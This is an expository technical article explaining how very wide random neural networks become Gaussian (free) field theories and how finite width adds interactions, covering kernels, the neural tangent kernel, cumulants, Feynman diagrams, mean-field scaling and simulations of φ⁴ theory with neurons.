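# Free field theory for neural networks: perturbation theory, saddle points and mean-field methods around the Gaussian limit

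## Why a very wide random network is a free field theory

Free field theory for neural networks applies the mathematics of statistical physics to the theory of deep learning. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Physicists who use this approach mostly study the function that the network computes rather than its individual weights. They calculate how probable each function is when the weights are random. If the network is very wide, the functions follow a Gaussian distribution, which physicists call a free field theory and can solve exactly. Networks of realistic width deviate from this distribution, and the deviations correspond to forces between particles in physics.

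Neal found the Gaussian limit in 1994 for networks with a single hidden layer, and in 1997 Williams worked out explicit formulas for two kinds of neuron. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, and Matthews and colleagues (2018) extended the result to deep networks at about the same time. Also in 2018, Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel, a companion result about training by gradient descent. Other designs have a Gaussian limit too. *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) replaces width with the number of channels for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and with the number of attention heads for transformers, the design behind language models.

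### The Gaussian limit

The smallest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer. An input x is a list of d numbers, say the pixel brightnesses of an image. Neuron i in the hidden layer takes a weighted sum of them, wᵢ·x (its preactivation), and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. The output adds up all N neurons with weights aᵢ:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

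N is the width. We independently draw each aᵢ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and each component of wᵢ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Engineers commonly start training from a similar draw. Each draw produces a different f, so this procedure defines a probability distribution over functions.

For a fixed input x, f(x) is a random variable across draws, and it is a sum of N independent terms with the same distribution, each with mean zero because aᵢ has mean zero. If φ(w·x) has finite variance, the sum becomes Gaussian as N grows, by the central limit theorem, and the factor 1/√N keeps its variance constant. For several inputs, the vector of outputs (f(x₁), …, f(xₖ)) is a sum of N independent vectors, so it becomes jointly Gaussian by the multivariate version of the theorem. A random function whose values at every finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is called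 a Gaussian process.

A mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely. The mean here is zero. The covariance between the outputs on two inputs is the kernel, K:

K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)] = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ E[aᵢaⱼ] E[φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wⱼ·x′)] = E[φ(w·x) φ(w·x′)]

The terms with i ≠ j vanish. The remaining N terms are equal, so summing them gives a factor of N that cancels the 1/N. This formula holds at any width. Width affects only the shape of the distribution with this covariance.

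Cumulants measure that shape. A high-order moment, such as the average of f⁴, partly repeats information that the variance already contains, and the corresponding cumulant is what remains after subtracting that part. The cumulants are the derivatives at j = 0 of W(j) = ln E[exp(j f)]. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin, a variable equal to +1 or −1 with even odds, for which W(j) = ln cosh j. Its fourth moment is 1, whereas a Gaussian with the same variance has 3, so its fourth cumulant is −2. For a Gaussian, W is quadratic in j, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero.

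Cumulants give a second way to derive the limit, which also shows how large the corrections are at finite width. Cumulants of independent quantities add, and dividing a quantity by √N divides its nth cumulant by N^(n/2). The nth cumulant of f therefore scales as N × N^(−n/2) = N^(1−n/2). The second cumulant stays constant as N grows, the fourth (the first correction at finite width) falls like 1/N, and the sixth falls like 1/N².

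### One kernel value, and Wick's theorem

For some activation functions the average over w has a closed form. With φ = erf, an S-shaped curve much like the hyperbolic tangent, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin( 2c(x, x′) / √[(1 + 2c(x, x))(1 + 2c(x′, x′))] ), where c(x, x′) = x·x′/d

For two inputs with c(x, x) = c(x′, x′) = 1 and c(x, x′) = 0.5, we get K(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.216 and K(x, x) = (2/π) arcsin(2/3) ≈ 0.465. The outputs have correlation 0.216/0.465 ≈ 0.47, slightly below the inputs' correlation of 0.5.

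These numbers settle every other statistic of the two outputs. The tool is Wick's theorem: for Gaussian variables with mean zero, the average of a product is a sum over all ways of pairing up the factors, with one kernel value per pair. Four factors allow three pairings:

E[f₁ f₂ f₃ f₄] = K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃

Products of an odd number of factors average to zero. Setting f₁ = f₂ = f(x) and f₃ = f₄ = f(x′) gives E[f(x)² f(x′)²] = 0.465² + 2 × 0.216² ≈ 0.309, against 0.216 if the two outputs were independent. (This last figure matches the kernel value only because of rounding.) An infinitely wide random network thus has no "independent higher-order statistical structure" beyond its kernel (*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, 2026).

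### The action, and what is "free" about it

Physicists describe a distribution by its action S, which is minus the logarithm of the probability, up to a constant. If f is the vector of outputs on a finite set of inputs and K the matrix of kernel values between them, the Gaussian has the action

S(f) = ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

For the two inputs above, outputs (1, 1) have action 1.47 and outputs (1, −1) have action 4.03. The second pair is about thirteen times less probable, since exp(4.03 − 1.47) ≈ 13. A random network strongly prefers similar answers on similar inputs, before it has seen any data. Refining the set of inputs until it fills the whole space turns the sums into integrals over the input distribution μ:

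S[f] = ½ ∬ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′) dμ(x) dμ(x′)

Here K⁻¹ is the inverse of K as an operator: applying one after the other returns the function unchanged.

Halverson, Maiti and Stoner (2020), in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory*, matched the terms used for neural networks to those of field theory. The field is the network function f. The points of space are inputs, so an image of 784 pixels is one point in a 784-dimensional space. The kernel is the propagator, or two-point function. A theory with a quadratic action is called free because, in particle physics, it describes particles that do not interact. Any term in the action beyond quadratic order is an interaction.

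The network's randomness comes from the draw of the weights, not from quantum effects, despite the borrowed vocabulary. A closer physical analogy is a warm membrane whose height fluctuates from point to point. The mathematics also differs from the usual free action in physics, which contains derivatives that tie each point to its immediate neighbours. A network's inverse kernel generally contains no derivatives and can link distant inputs directly.

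### Deeper networks

The central limit argument needs some care when there is more than one hidden layer. Neurons in the second hidden layer all receive input from the same random first layer, so unlike the hidden neurons in the network above, they are not exactly independent.

Helias and colleagues resolve this by first holding the lower layer fixed. The preactivations h of the next layer are then exactly Gaussian and independent across neurons, since they are linear in Gaussian weights drawn independently of the lower layer. Up to a factor for the weight variance, their covariance is C(x, x′) = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(hⱼ(x)) φ(hⱼ(x′)), where j runs over the N neurons of the lower layer. C depends on the lower layer's draw, so the full distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances. Because C is an average over N neurons, the probability that it deviates from its typical value falls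 off as exp(−N γ(C)), where γ does not depend on N, and at large N the mixture reduces to a single Gaussian.

Repeating the step layer by layer gives a recursion for the kernel, which Lee and colleagues write for general weight variance σ_w² and bias variance σ_b² (a bias is a random constant added to each preactivation):

K⁽ˡ⁾(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(u′)]

K⁽⁰⁾(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d

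The pair (u, u′) is Gaussian with mean zero, variances K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x, x) and K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x′, x′), and covariance K⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾(x, x′). These three numbers are enough to compute the next layer's kernel for x and x′, regardless of the layer widths or the number of pixels in the inputs. In the erf example, with σ_w² = 1 and no biases, the second hidden layer changes the variance from 0.465 to 0.320 and the covariance from 0.216 to 0.144. The correlation falls from 0.50 before the first hidden layer to 0.47 after it and 0.45 after the second. The output kernel of a network with L hidden layers is K⁽ᴸ⁾. If the average has no closed form, the two-dimensional integral can be evaluated numerically.

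Lee and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one at a time, which makes the induction easy, and gave a second derivation that does not depend on the order of the limits. Matthews and colleagues let the layer widths grow together. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019) describes the early arguments as having "varying degrees of rigor", which is fair, but the conclusion is not in dispute.

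### Learning from data in the limit

So far the network has learned nothing. Suppose there are P training examples, inputs x_μ with labels y_μ, and suppose each label equals the true function plus Gaussian noise of variance T. Bayesian learning multiplies the probability of each function under the random network (the prior) by the probability of the labels given that function. In the language of actions, it adds a term:

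S[f] = ½ ∬ f(x) K⁻¹(x, x′) f(x′) dμ(x) dμ(x′) + (1/2T) Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − y_μ)²

The new term is quadratic too, so the trained theory is still free and its solution is exact. The average prediction at a new input x₀ and its variance are

mean = k₀ᵀ (K + T·I)⁻¹ y

variance = K(x₀, x₀) − k₀ᵀ (K + T·I)⁻¹ k₀

where K is now the P × P matrix of kernel values between training inputs, I the identity matrix, and k₀ the list of kernel values between x₀ and each training input. Statisticians have long known this as Gaussian process regression. With the erf kernel, T = 0.1 and a single training example (input x, label 1), the prediction at x′ is 0.216/(0.465 + 0.1) ≈ 0.38. The labels do not appear in the variance at all, and K is the same matrix whatever the task.

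The Bayesian recipe also describes a training procedure. Langevin training is gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and a little random noise at every step. If it runs long enough to reach equilibrium, it samples networks from exactly this posterior, with T as the temperature.

Lee and colleagues compared the formula with ordinary networks trained by gradient-based methods on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), using the class labels as numerical targets. As the networks grew wider, their accuracy approached that of the Gaussian process, and the best Gaussian process often did better than the trained networks. Prediction errors also tended to be larger where the Gaussian process had higher variance.

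Plain gradient descent, with no noise and no weight decay, leads to a similar formula with a different kernel. Write θ_α for the individual weights and γ for the learning rate. When the weights follow the gradient of the squared error ½ Σ_μ (f(x_μ) − y_μ)², the chain rule gives

df(x)/dt = −γ Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) [f(x_μ) − y_μ], with Θ(x, x′) = Σ_α (∂f(x)/∂θ_α)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_α)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how much a gradient step on one input changes the output on another. The equation is exact for any network but not much use in general, because Θ changes as the weights do. For the one-hidden-layer network,

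Θ(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) φ(wᵢ·x′) + (x·x′) (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ² φ̇(wᵢ·x) φ̇(wᵢ·x′)

with φ̇ the slope of φ. The first sum comes from the output weights and tends to K, the second from the hidden weights. Both are averages over N neurons, so at large N they hardly depend on the draw. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit Θ also stays constant throughout training. The equation is then linear, and the outputs on the training inputs relax exponentially to the labels: f(t) = y − exp(−γΘt)(y − f(0)).

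After long training, the prediction on a new input, averaged over random starting weights, is given by the regression formula with Θ in place of K and T = 0. The variance around that average differs from the Bayesian posterior variance because each trained network's prediction still depends on the function it started from.

### Which functions come first

The regression formula fits the labels more closely along eigenvectors of the kernel with larger eigenvalues. On the training inputs, the average prediction is K(K + T·I)⁻¹y. This multiplies the component of the label vector y along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue m by m/(m + T). In the two-input example, the eigenvectors correspond to the sum and the difference of the outputs, with m = 0.681 and m = 0.248. With both inputs in the training set and T = 0.1, the average prediction recovers 87% of the sum of the labels and 71% of their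 difference.

For a large training set the matrix eigenvalues grow in proportion to P. They approach Pλ, where λ is an eigenvalue of the kernel over the whole input distribution, defined by ∫ K(x, x′) ψ(x′) dμ(x′) = λψ(x) with eigenfunction ψ. The learned fraction of each eigenfunction is then roughly

λ / (λ + T/P)

An eigenfunction is half learned when P = T/λ. With T = 1 and P = 100, a network learns 91% of a component with λ = 0.1, half of one with λ = 0.01 and 9% of one with λ = 0.001. Gradient descent also learns components with larger eigenvalues first, because the error along an eigenfunction decays like exp(−γPλt), where λ is now an eigenvalue of Θ.

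The word "roughly" covers a real gap. The formula is accurate when the squared error is small compared with T, and practitioners often want T near zero, where it would promise perfect learning from very few examples. What happens instead is that the components the network cannot yet learn act as extra noise on the ones it can. A better approximation replaces T by an effective noise T_eff that solves

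T_eff = T + Σₖ 1/(P/T_eff + 1/λₖ)

Each unlearnable component adds about its λ to the noise. Ringel and colleagues tested the simple formula and the effective-noise theory on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 10,000 images and T = 10⁻⁸. The effective-noise theory matched the measured errors well, but the simple formula matched them poorly.

For fully connected networks and inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions with large λ are polynomials of low degree. By symmetry, the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so its eigenfunctions are polynomials that fall into groups by degree, and all members of a group share one eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to a number of order one, so a group with many members must have a small eigenvalue, and the number of members grows like d to the power of the degree. With d = 100 there are 100 linear functions,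 about 5,000 quadratic ones and about 170,000 cubic ones, and the network needs roughly that many examples to begin learning each kind.

Ringel and colleagues argue that the scaling should survive for real images, which are not spread evenly over a sphere. If so, a fully connected network in this limit would need examples numbering the cube of the image dimension to learn a product of three neighbouring pixel values. A convolutional network that looks at patches of 27 numbers would need about 20,000 (27³).

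### Why the hidden layers stand still

The kernel stays fixed throughout this learning. Because of the factor 1/√N in front of the sum, there is no feature learning in the limit, meaning that the labels do not change the hidden representations.

The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ includes that factor of 1/√N, so gradient descent moves wᵢ by an amount of order 1/√N. This changes the output by order 1/√N times 1/√N, or 1/N. The contributions of the N neurons add in the same direction, so together they change the output by an amount of order one, which is enough to fit the labels. Each neuron's preactivation shifts by only order 1/√N. At infinite width, the network therefore learns the task while every hidden neuron responds to every input as it did before training.

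The Bayesian version of the argument is a comparison of sizes. Moving the hidden-layer covariance C away from its typical value costs N γ(C) in the action. The training data can offer a gain of order P in return. With P fixed and N going to infinity, the cost always wins. (Real training sets often contain far more examples than a layer has neurons, so in practice the comparison can easily go the other way.)

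In the infinite-width limit the lower layers stay random, which counts against the limit as a description of working networks. Engineers routinely take the trained layers of one network, put new layers on top and train the result for a different task, which would help little if the reused layers were still random. Ringel and colleagues report that for convolutional networks the Gaussian process underperforms the finite network by around 5%, depending on the design.

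The choice of 1/√N is a convention, however, and a different one gives a different limit. Under standard scaling the output weights, with the prefactor included, have variance proportional to 1/N, as above. Mean-field scaling makes them smaller by a further factor of √N:

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)

The output of the untrained network now shrinks to zero as the width grows, and its derivative with respect to wᵢ is of order 1/N. Training at a reasonable speed requires raising the learning rate in proportion to N. Each wᵢ then moves by an amount of order one at any width, so the hidden layer keeps learning even when it is infinitely wide. In the Bayesian setting, the corresponding step is to lower the noise variance T by a factor of N along with the kernel. Fitting the labels then contributes to the action at order N, the same order as the increase in the action from moving C, so the labels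 can reshape the hidden layer.

### Three meanings of "mean field"

The name of that scaling causes confusion, because the literature uses "mean field" for three separate things.

In work on signal propagation, "mean-field theory" means the kernel recursion for an untrained network with standard scaling. Poole and colleagues (2016) and Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) used this recursion to study how the similarity of two inputs changes from layer to layer. Lee and colleagues point out that their own recursion is identical.

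The mean-field limit of a trained network means infinite width with the 1/N output. Here the hidden neurons do move during training.

A mean-field approximation, in the older sense from physics, is a method of calculation that works under either scaling. It applies when an interaction contains a sum of many weakly correlated terms, which fluctuates little around its average. One replaces the sum by its average, which leaves a quadratic action, and then requires the average to agree with the action it helped to define. Ringel and colleagues demonstrate it on a free theory with eigenvalues λₖ and an added interaction u(∫ f² dμ)². Writing M for the average of ∫ f² dμ, they replace the interaction by 2uM ∫ f² dμ. This changes the variance of each component from λₖ to 1/(1/λₖ + 4uM), and since M is the sum of those variances,

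M = Σₖ 1/(1/λₖ + 4uM)

M appears on both sides of the equation, and a computer can solve for it in moments. The equation for T_eff has the same structure and comes from the same kind of approximation. The method can handle interactions too strong for perturbation theory because its solution for M can't be reproduced by any finite number of terms in a power series in u. Its accuracy depends on how many components contribute to the sum. If one or two dominate, the fluctuations are as large as the average, and replacing the sum with its average fails.

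## How finite width adds interactions

A random network with one hidden layer has the same kernel at every width, but at finite width its outputs are not Gaussian. The fourth cumulant measures the largest part of this deviation from a Gaussian. This cumulant has an exact formula and determines the first interaction term in the action.

### The fourth cumulant

Take f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x) with standard scaling, and write φ₁ for φ(w·x₁), φ₂ for φ(w·x₂) and so on. Because the cumulants of independent neurons add, the fourth cumulant of f is 1/N times that of a single term aφ. Since E[a²] = 1 and E[a⁴] = 3,

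κ₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (1/N) { 3 E[φ₁φ₂φ₃φ₄] − K₁₂K₃₄ − K₁₃K₂₄ − K₁₄K₂₃ }

When all four inputs coincide, this becomes

κ₄ = (3/N) { E[φ⁴] − E[φ²]² } = (3/N) Var(φ²)

The variance of φ² appears because f(x) follows a mixture of Gaussians, as in the argument for deeper networks. For fixed hidden weights, f(x) is Gaussian with variance C = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x)², which varies with the draw of those weights. The mixture has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a single Gaussian, and its fourth cumulant is three times the variance of C.

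The ReLU activation, φ(z) = max(0, z), makes a good test case because the averages are easy. Suppose the preactivation z is Gaussian with variance 1. Half of the time φ is zero, so its even moments are half those of z: E[φ²] = 1/2 and E[φ⁴] = 3/2. The output then has variance 1/2 and fourth cumulant

κ₄ = (3/N)(3/2 − 1/4) = 3.75/N

Dividing the fourth cumulant by the square of the variance gives the excess kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that does not depend on units. Here it is 15/N. At N = 100 that is 0.15, which would be hard to see in a histogram. At N = 5 it is 3, the same as for a double exponential distribution. Extra layers make the excess kurtosis larger.

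The effect of an interaction is clearest for two inputs whose kernel value is zero. Take ReLU neurons without biases and the inputs x and −x. A neuron that is active on x outputs zero on −x, so K(x, −x) = 0, and the two network outputs are independent at infinite width. At width N, the formula gives κ₄(x, x, −x, −x) = −1/(4N), so E[f(x)² f(−x)²] = ¼(1 − 1/N). When more neurons are active on x, fewer are active on −x, so a large output on one input tends to come with a small output on the other. When N = 1, f(x)f(−x) is always zero because the only neuron is active on just one of the two inputs.

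### The quartic term and its normalization problem

To turn the cumulant into an action, start with the output on a single input, measured in standard deviations and called u. Write γ for its excess kurtosis. A standard result in statistics, the Edgeworth expansion, corrects the Gaussian density to first order in γ by the factor 1 + (γ/24)(u⁴ − 6u² + 3). Minus the logarithm of the corrected density is

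S(u) = ½(1 + γ/2) u² − (γ/24) u⁴ + constant

For the ReLU network with N = 100, this is 0.5375u² − 0.00625u⁴. The quadratic coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.5375, which offsets the quartic term and keeps the variance at 1.

With many inputs, the quartic term becomes

−(1/24) Σ κ₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) g(x₁) g(x₂) g(x₃) g(x₄), with g = K⁻¹f

where the sum runs over all choices of four inputs. The interaction links four different inputs at once, whereas the interactions in particle physics act at a single point. Higher powers of f carry higher powers of 1/N: the leading coefficient of f⁶ is of order 1/N², that of f⁸ of order 1/N³, and so on. For the ReLU network the coefficient of u⁶ is about +2.2/N².

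A positive kurtosis makes the coefficient of u⁴ negative, so the quartic action S eventually falls without limit as |u| grows, and exp(−S) cannot be normalized. At N = 100, S peaks at 6.6 standard deviations, where outputs almost never occur. At N = 5, the action is 1.25u² − 0.125u⁴, which peaks at 2.2 standard deviations, well within the range of ordinary outputs.

The truncated action can therefore be used only perturbatively, by expanding exp(−S) in powers of the quartic term and averaging each power over the Gaussian. Each of these averages is finite. Including the sextic term makes the distribution normalizable for this particular network, but the sextic and quartic terms are equal in magnitude at |u| ≈ 0.53√N, which is about five standard deviations at N = 100 and little more than one at N = 5.

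Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) derived the exact distribution of a finite network's output on a single input, for linear and ReLU activations, without using the expansion. In a network with one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons, the number of active neurons follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N coin tosses. If n neurons are active, the output is 1/√N times a sum of n products of two independent Gaussians.

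The tails of this distribution fall off roughly like exp(−√N |f|), so the true action is a parabola near zero that straightens into two lines far from it. The negative quartic term is the start of that straightening. The distribution also has a spike at exactly zero, because all N neurons output zero on a given input with probability 2⁻ᴺ, or 1 in 32 for N = 5. At large N this probability is smaller than any power of 1/N, so perturbation theory cannot capture the spike at any order.

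### One Feynman diagram, worked in full

Exact results of this kind cover one input at a time. For correlations between several inputs, physicists expand in the quartic term and organize the result with Feynman diagrams. Each line in a diagram represents one pair of factors in Wick's theorem.

Suppose the action contains an extra term λ∫f(y)⁴ dy, where y runs over input space and λ is small. To first order, this multiplies the Gaussian weight by 1 − λ∫f(y)⁴ dy. The moment E[f₁f₂f₃f₄] then changes by

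−λ ∫ E[f₁ f₂ f₃ f₄ f(y) f(y) f(y) f(y)] dy

before normalization, with the average taken over the Gaussian. Eight factors allow 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 pairings. To draw them, put a dot with one line-end at each of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ and a dot with four line-ends at y, and connect the ends in pairs. Only three different pictures result:

- In 24 pairings, every x connects to y. (x₁ has four ends at y to choose from, x₂ has three, x₃ has two and x₄ has one.)
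- In 72 pairings, two of the x's connect to each other and the other two connect to y, where the two spare ends close into a loop.
- In 9 pairings, the x's connect among themselves and so do the ends at y.

The group of 9 cancels when one divides by the total probability, which λ also changes. The group of 72 amounts to a change in the kernel. In a network with one hidden layer the kernel does not depend on width, because the shift in the quadratic coefficient cancels that change, so Halverson and colleagues discard these diagrams and use the exact kernel for every line. What remains is the fourth cumulant:

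κ₄(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = −24 λ ∫ K(x₁, y) K(x₂, y) K(x₃, y) K(x₄, y) dy

With a single input of variance 1, there is no integral over inputs, and λ = −0.00625 gives κ₄ = 0.15, the excess kurtosis of the ReLU network with N = 100.

The same rules handle larger moments. For six outputs at first order, four of them meet at y and the remaining two connect directly. There are 15 ways to choose the direct pair, so for a single input the diagrams give E[f⁶] ≈ 15K³ + 15Kκ₄. The exact answer adds the sixth cumulant, which for the ReLU network is 82.5/N². A comparison shows how far first-order perturbation theory can go:

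| Width N | Excess kurtosis | Share of E[f⁶] from the Gaussian alone | Share with the quartic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 17% | 69% |
| 20 | 0.75 | 54% | 94% |
| 100 | 0.15 | 87% | 99.6% |

### Reading off the power of N

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, found a counting rule for how fast certain averages over random weights shrink as width grows. The quantity averaged is a product of m factors. Each factor is the output f on some input, or a derivative of f with respect to the weights, and the derivatives come in matching pairs summed over all weights. The neural tangent kernel, Σ_α (∂f/∂θ_α)(∂f/∂θ_α), is such a product with m = 2.

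Draw a dot for each factor and join two dots if they share a summed derivative. The dots fall into connected clusters. If nₑ clusters contain an even number of dots and nₒ contain an odd number, the average grows no faster than Nˢ, with

s = nₑ + nₒ/2 − m/2

With one hidden layer, the exponent follows from counting factors of N. Every factor of f brings 1/√N, which accounts for −m/2. Every independent sum over neurons brings a factor of N, so the rest of the exponent is the largest possible number of independent sums. Two factors that share a derivative must use the same neuron, because each hidden or output weight belongs to only one neuron, so each cluster has a single neuron to sum over. An odd cluster contains an odd number of output weights aᵢ, so it averages to zero unless it shares its neuron with another odd cluster. Two odd clusters therefore contribute one sum between them.

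The tangent kernel has one even cluster, so s = 1 − 1 = 0 and the kernel stays finite as N grows. Its rate of change at the start of training involves the average of Σ_αβ (∂_α f)(∂_β f)(∂_α ∂_β f) f, where the first three factors form one cluster and the last f forms another. Both clusters are odd, so s = 1 − 2 = −1, and the kernel changes only at order 1/N.

Dyer and Gur-Ari conjectured the general rule for networks whose hidden layers all widen together. They proved it for linear activations at any depth, for ReLU networks when all the inputs are equal, and for smooth activations with one hidden layer. To test it in other cases, they measured six averages in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, using linear, ReLU and tanh activations. None of the exponents exceeded the bound by more than fitting error. In the case with a bound of −2, the measured exponents were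 −2.05, −2.01 and −1.99.

The bound is not always tight. For one average with a bound of −1, the tanh networks gave −0.98 but the linear and ReLU networks gave −2.01. The rule also doesn't give coefficients, and it applies to whole averages, not cumulants. For E[f₁f₂f₃f₄] it gives s = 0, which is correct because the Gaussian part survives at infinite width. The 1/N cumulant inside that average has to be calculated separately.

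### Fitting the coupling to real networks

Halverson and colleagues tested the quartic action on untrained networks with one hidden layer and single-number inputs. They used three activations: erf, ReLU, and a normalized exponential that gives a kernel depending only on the distance between inputs. The width N ranged from 2 to 1,000, with ten million random networks at each width. The kernel matched its infinite-width value at every width, up to sampling noise. The fourth and sixth moments deviated from the Gaussian prediction in proportion to 1/N until the deviations were too small to distinguish from noise. The sixth cumulant fell as 1/N² for the ReLU and exponential networks, while for erf it was too small to detect at any width.

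They then assumed that the interaction has the simple form λ∫f(y)⁴ dy with a constant λ, measured λ from the fourth moments, and used it to predict the sixth moments. The networks had width 5 for erf, 20 for ReLU and 1,000 for the exponential activation. The exponential network's hidden values vary so much that its fourth cumulant is about 161/N. In every case the quartic term closed most of the gap between the Gaussian prediction and the measurements, and for the exponential network the match was excellent.

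In a further test, they fitted λ on one set of inputs and predicted the deviation of the fourth moments on another set, larger by a factor of √2. The average error was 0.0145% for the exponential network, 0.0035% for ReLU and 0.030% for erf. Letting λ vary with y reduced the erf error to 0.0042%. A term linking two separate points made hardly any difference for ReLU and increased the error for the other two. (All the fitted cumulants were positive, so λ itself is negative, and these actions have the normalization problem too.)

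These errors are small, but the inputs made the task easy. The erf and exponential networks received inputs within 0.02 of one another, so their outputs at different inputs had correlations above 0.999. The ReLU networks had no biases and only positive inputs, so doubling an input exactly doubled the output. In all three cases, the six outputs were practically one random number, up to a known factor. The experiments confirm that a single coupling links the fourth moment to the sixth, the comparison made in the table above, but they provide very little evidence about how the interaction depends on the inputs. Halverson and colleagues chose these inputs because an interaction at a single point works well for them.

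The ReLU kernel grows with the size of the input, so the integral over y diverges unless one stops it at some cutoff Λ. The integral grows like Λ^(d+4), where d is the input dimension, and λ must shrink by the same factor to leave the predictions unchanged. Physicists call such an adjustment a renormalization group flow. Halverson and colleagues measured λ for many cutoffs in one, two and three dimensions and found the expected slopes. However, they computed λ by dividing the measured cumulant by this same integral, which almost guaranteed those slopes.

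### Rebuilding the action, and neurons that depend on each other

Demirtas, Halverson and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network field theories*, gave a systematic method for recovering the action from known cumulants, so the form of the interaction doesn't have to be guessed. The usual Feynman diagrams compute a cumulant, with couplings as the dots and kernels as the lines. This method reverses them to compute a coupling, using cumulants as the dots and inverse kernels as the lines.

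At order 1/N, one diagram, a fourth cumulant with four inverse kernels attached, gives the quartic term from earlier. At order 1/N², the sextic coupling has two contributions, one from the sixth cumulant and one from a pair of fourth cumulants joined by a line. For the ReLU network, these are −0.92/N² and +3.13/N², which sum to the +2.2/N² quoted above.

The central limit theorem assumes that the neurons are independent as well as numerous. Demirtas and colleagues showed that dependence between neurons is therefore a second source of interactions, and it can persist at infinite width. For example, suppose we multiply all the output weights of a network by a common random factor s, where s² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average variance is unchanged and any two output weights are still uncorrelated. But the network's output is now a mixture of two distributions with different variances,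 and its excess kurtosis is 0.75 even at infinite width.

This gives physicists a way to design a field theory. The standard example of an interacting field theory is φ⁴ theory, named after the quartic term in its action (φ is the field, written f here). Demirtas and colleagues start with a network of cosine neurons whose infinite-width limit is the ordinary free field theory of particle physics, including its derivative terms. They then multiply the joint probability of all the weights by exp(−(λ/4!) ∫f(x)⁴ dx), where f is the network's output. The weights are no longer independent, and at infinite width the network reproduces φ⁴ theory exactly.

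### What happens to these field theories at finite width

A computer can only simulate finitely many neurons. Sen and Vaidya (2025), in *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons*, calculated the resulting errors for φ⁴ theory to order 1/N. The finite-width interactions link distant points, so they can't replace the φ⁴ interaction and instead add an error to it. They found that the error in the corrected two-point and four-point functions scales as (Λξ)ᵈ/N, where Λ is now the largest momentum in the simulation, ξ is the distance over which the field stays correlated, and d is the dimension of space. (Λξ)ᵈ is roughly the number of distinguishable cells in a region of size ξ. For this error to be small with Λξ = 10 in four dimensions, N must be much larger than 10,000.

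In ordinary φ⁴ theory, many diagrams grow with the cutoff Λ, but renormalization absorbs this growth by adjusting the mass and the coupling. At finite width, this procedure breaks down. If a diagram pairs up 2n factors of f, the ordinary result requires each pair to be on a different neuron, which can happen in N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1) ways instead of Nⁿ. A four-point diagram with one interaction has four pairs and is multiplied by about 1 − 6/N, while one with two interactions has six pairs and is multiplied by about 1 − 15/N. Because these factors differ, the diagrams no longer cancel exactly, and a remainder that depends on Λ survives at order 1/N.

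Sen and Vaidya proposed dropping from ∫f⁴ every term in which two of the four factors come from the same neuron. This removes the worst errors in the two-point and four-point functions, but in four dimensions the six-point function still depends on the cutoff.

Much of the error depends on how one sets up the neurons. A cosine neuron has a momentum, given by its input weights, and an amplitude. To match the free field, only the product of each momentum's probability and the average squared amplitude at that momentum has to be correct. Earlier work spread the momenta evenly up to the cutoff and gave neurons with high momentum small amplitudes. Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory*, showed that it is better to give every neuron the same amplitude and make high momenta less probable.

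The reason is that the fourth cumulant is large when neurons contribute very unequally. In two dimensions, with a cutoff of 100 times the particle mass m, Zhang's formulas imply an excess kurtosis at a single point of about 340/N for the older choice and −1.5/N for equal amplitudes. Zhang checked the prediction on four-point functions with 100 million networks at each of three widths from 30 to 100. The results were off by orders of magnitude with the older choice and far closer with equal amplitudes. Extrapolating to infinite width recovered the free theory within the error bars for both choices.

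Extrapolation does not reduce random noise, though. Even with the best design, the number of networks needed to measure a two-point function at distance r grows like exp(2mr). At ten times the correlation length 1/m, this factor is about 500 million. The standard method of simulating fields on a grid has the same problem.

Ferko and Mutchler (2026), in *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*, asked whether a finite network could match a quantum theory exactly. Their clearest negative result is that a network combining N fixed functions of time with random coefficients cannot match a single quantum particle, whose position is a random function of time. If N = 5, for example, the network's fluctuations at any six times depend on only five random numbers, so some fixed combination of the six outputs never fluctuates. The particle's positions have no such combination at any number of distinct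 times, because its two-point function is a mixture of exponentials exp(−m|t − s|). The result holds for any choice of the N functions, however jagged.

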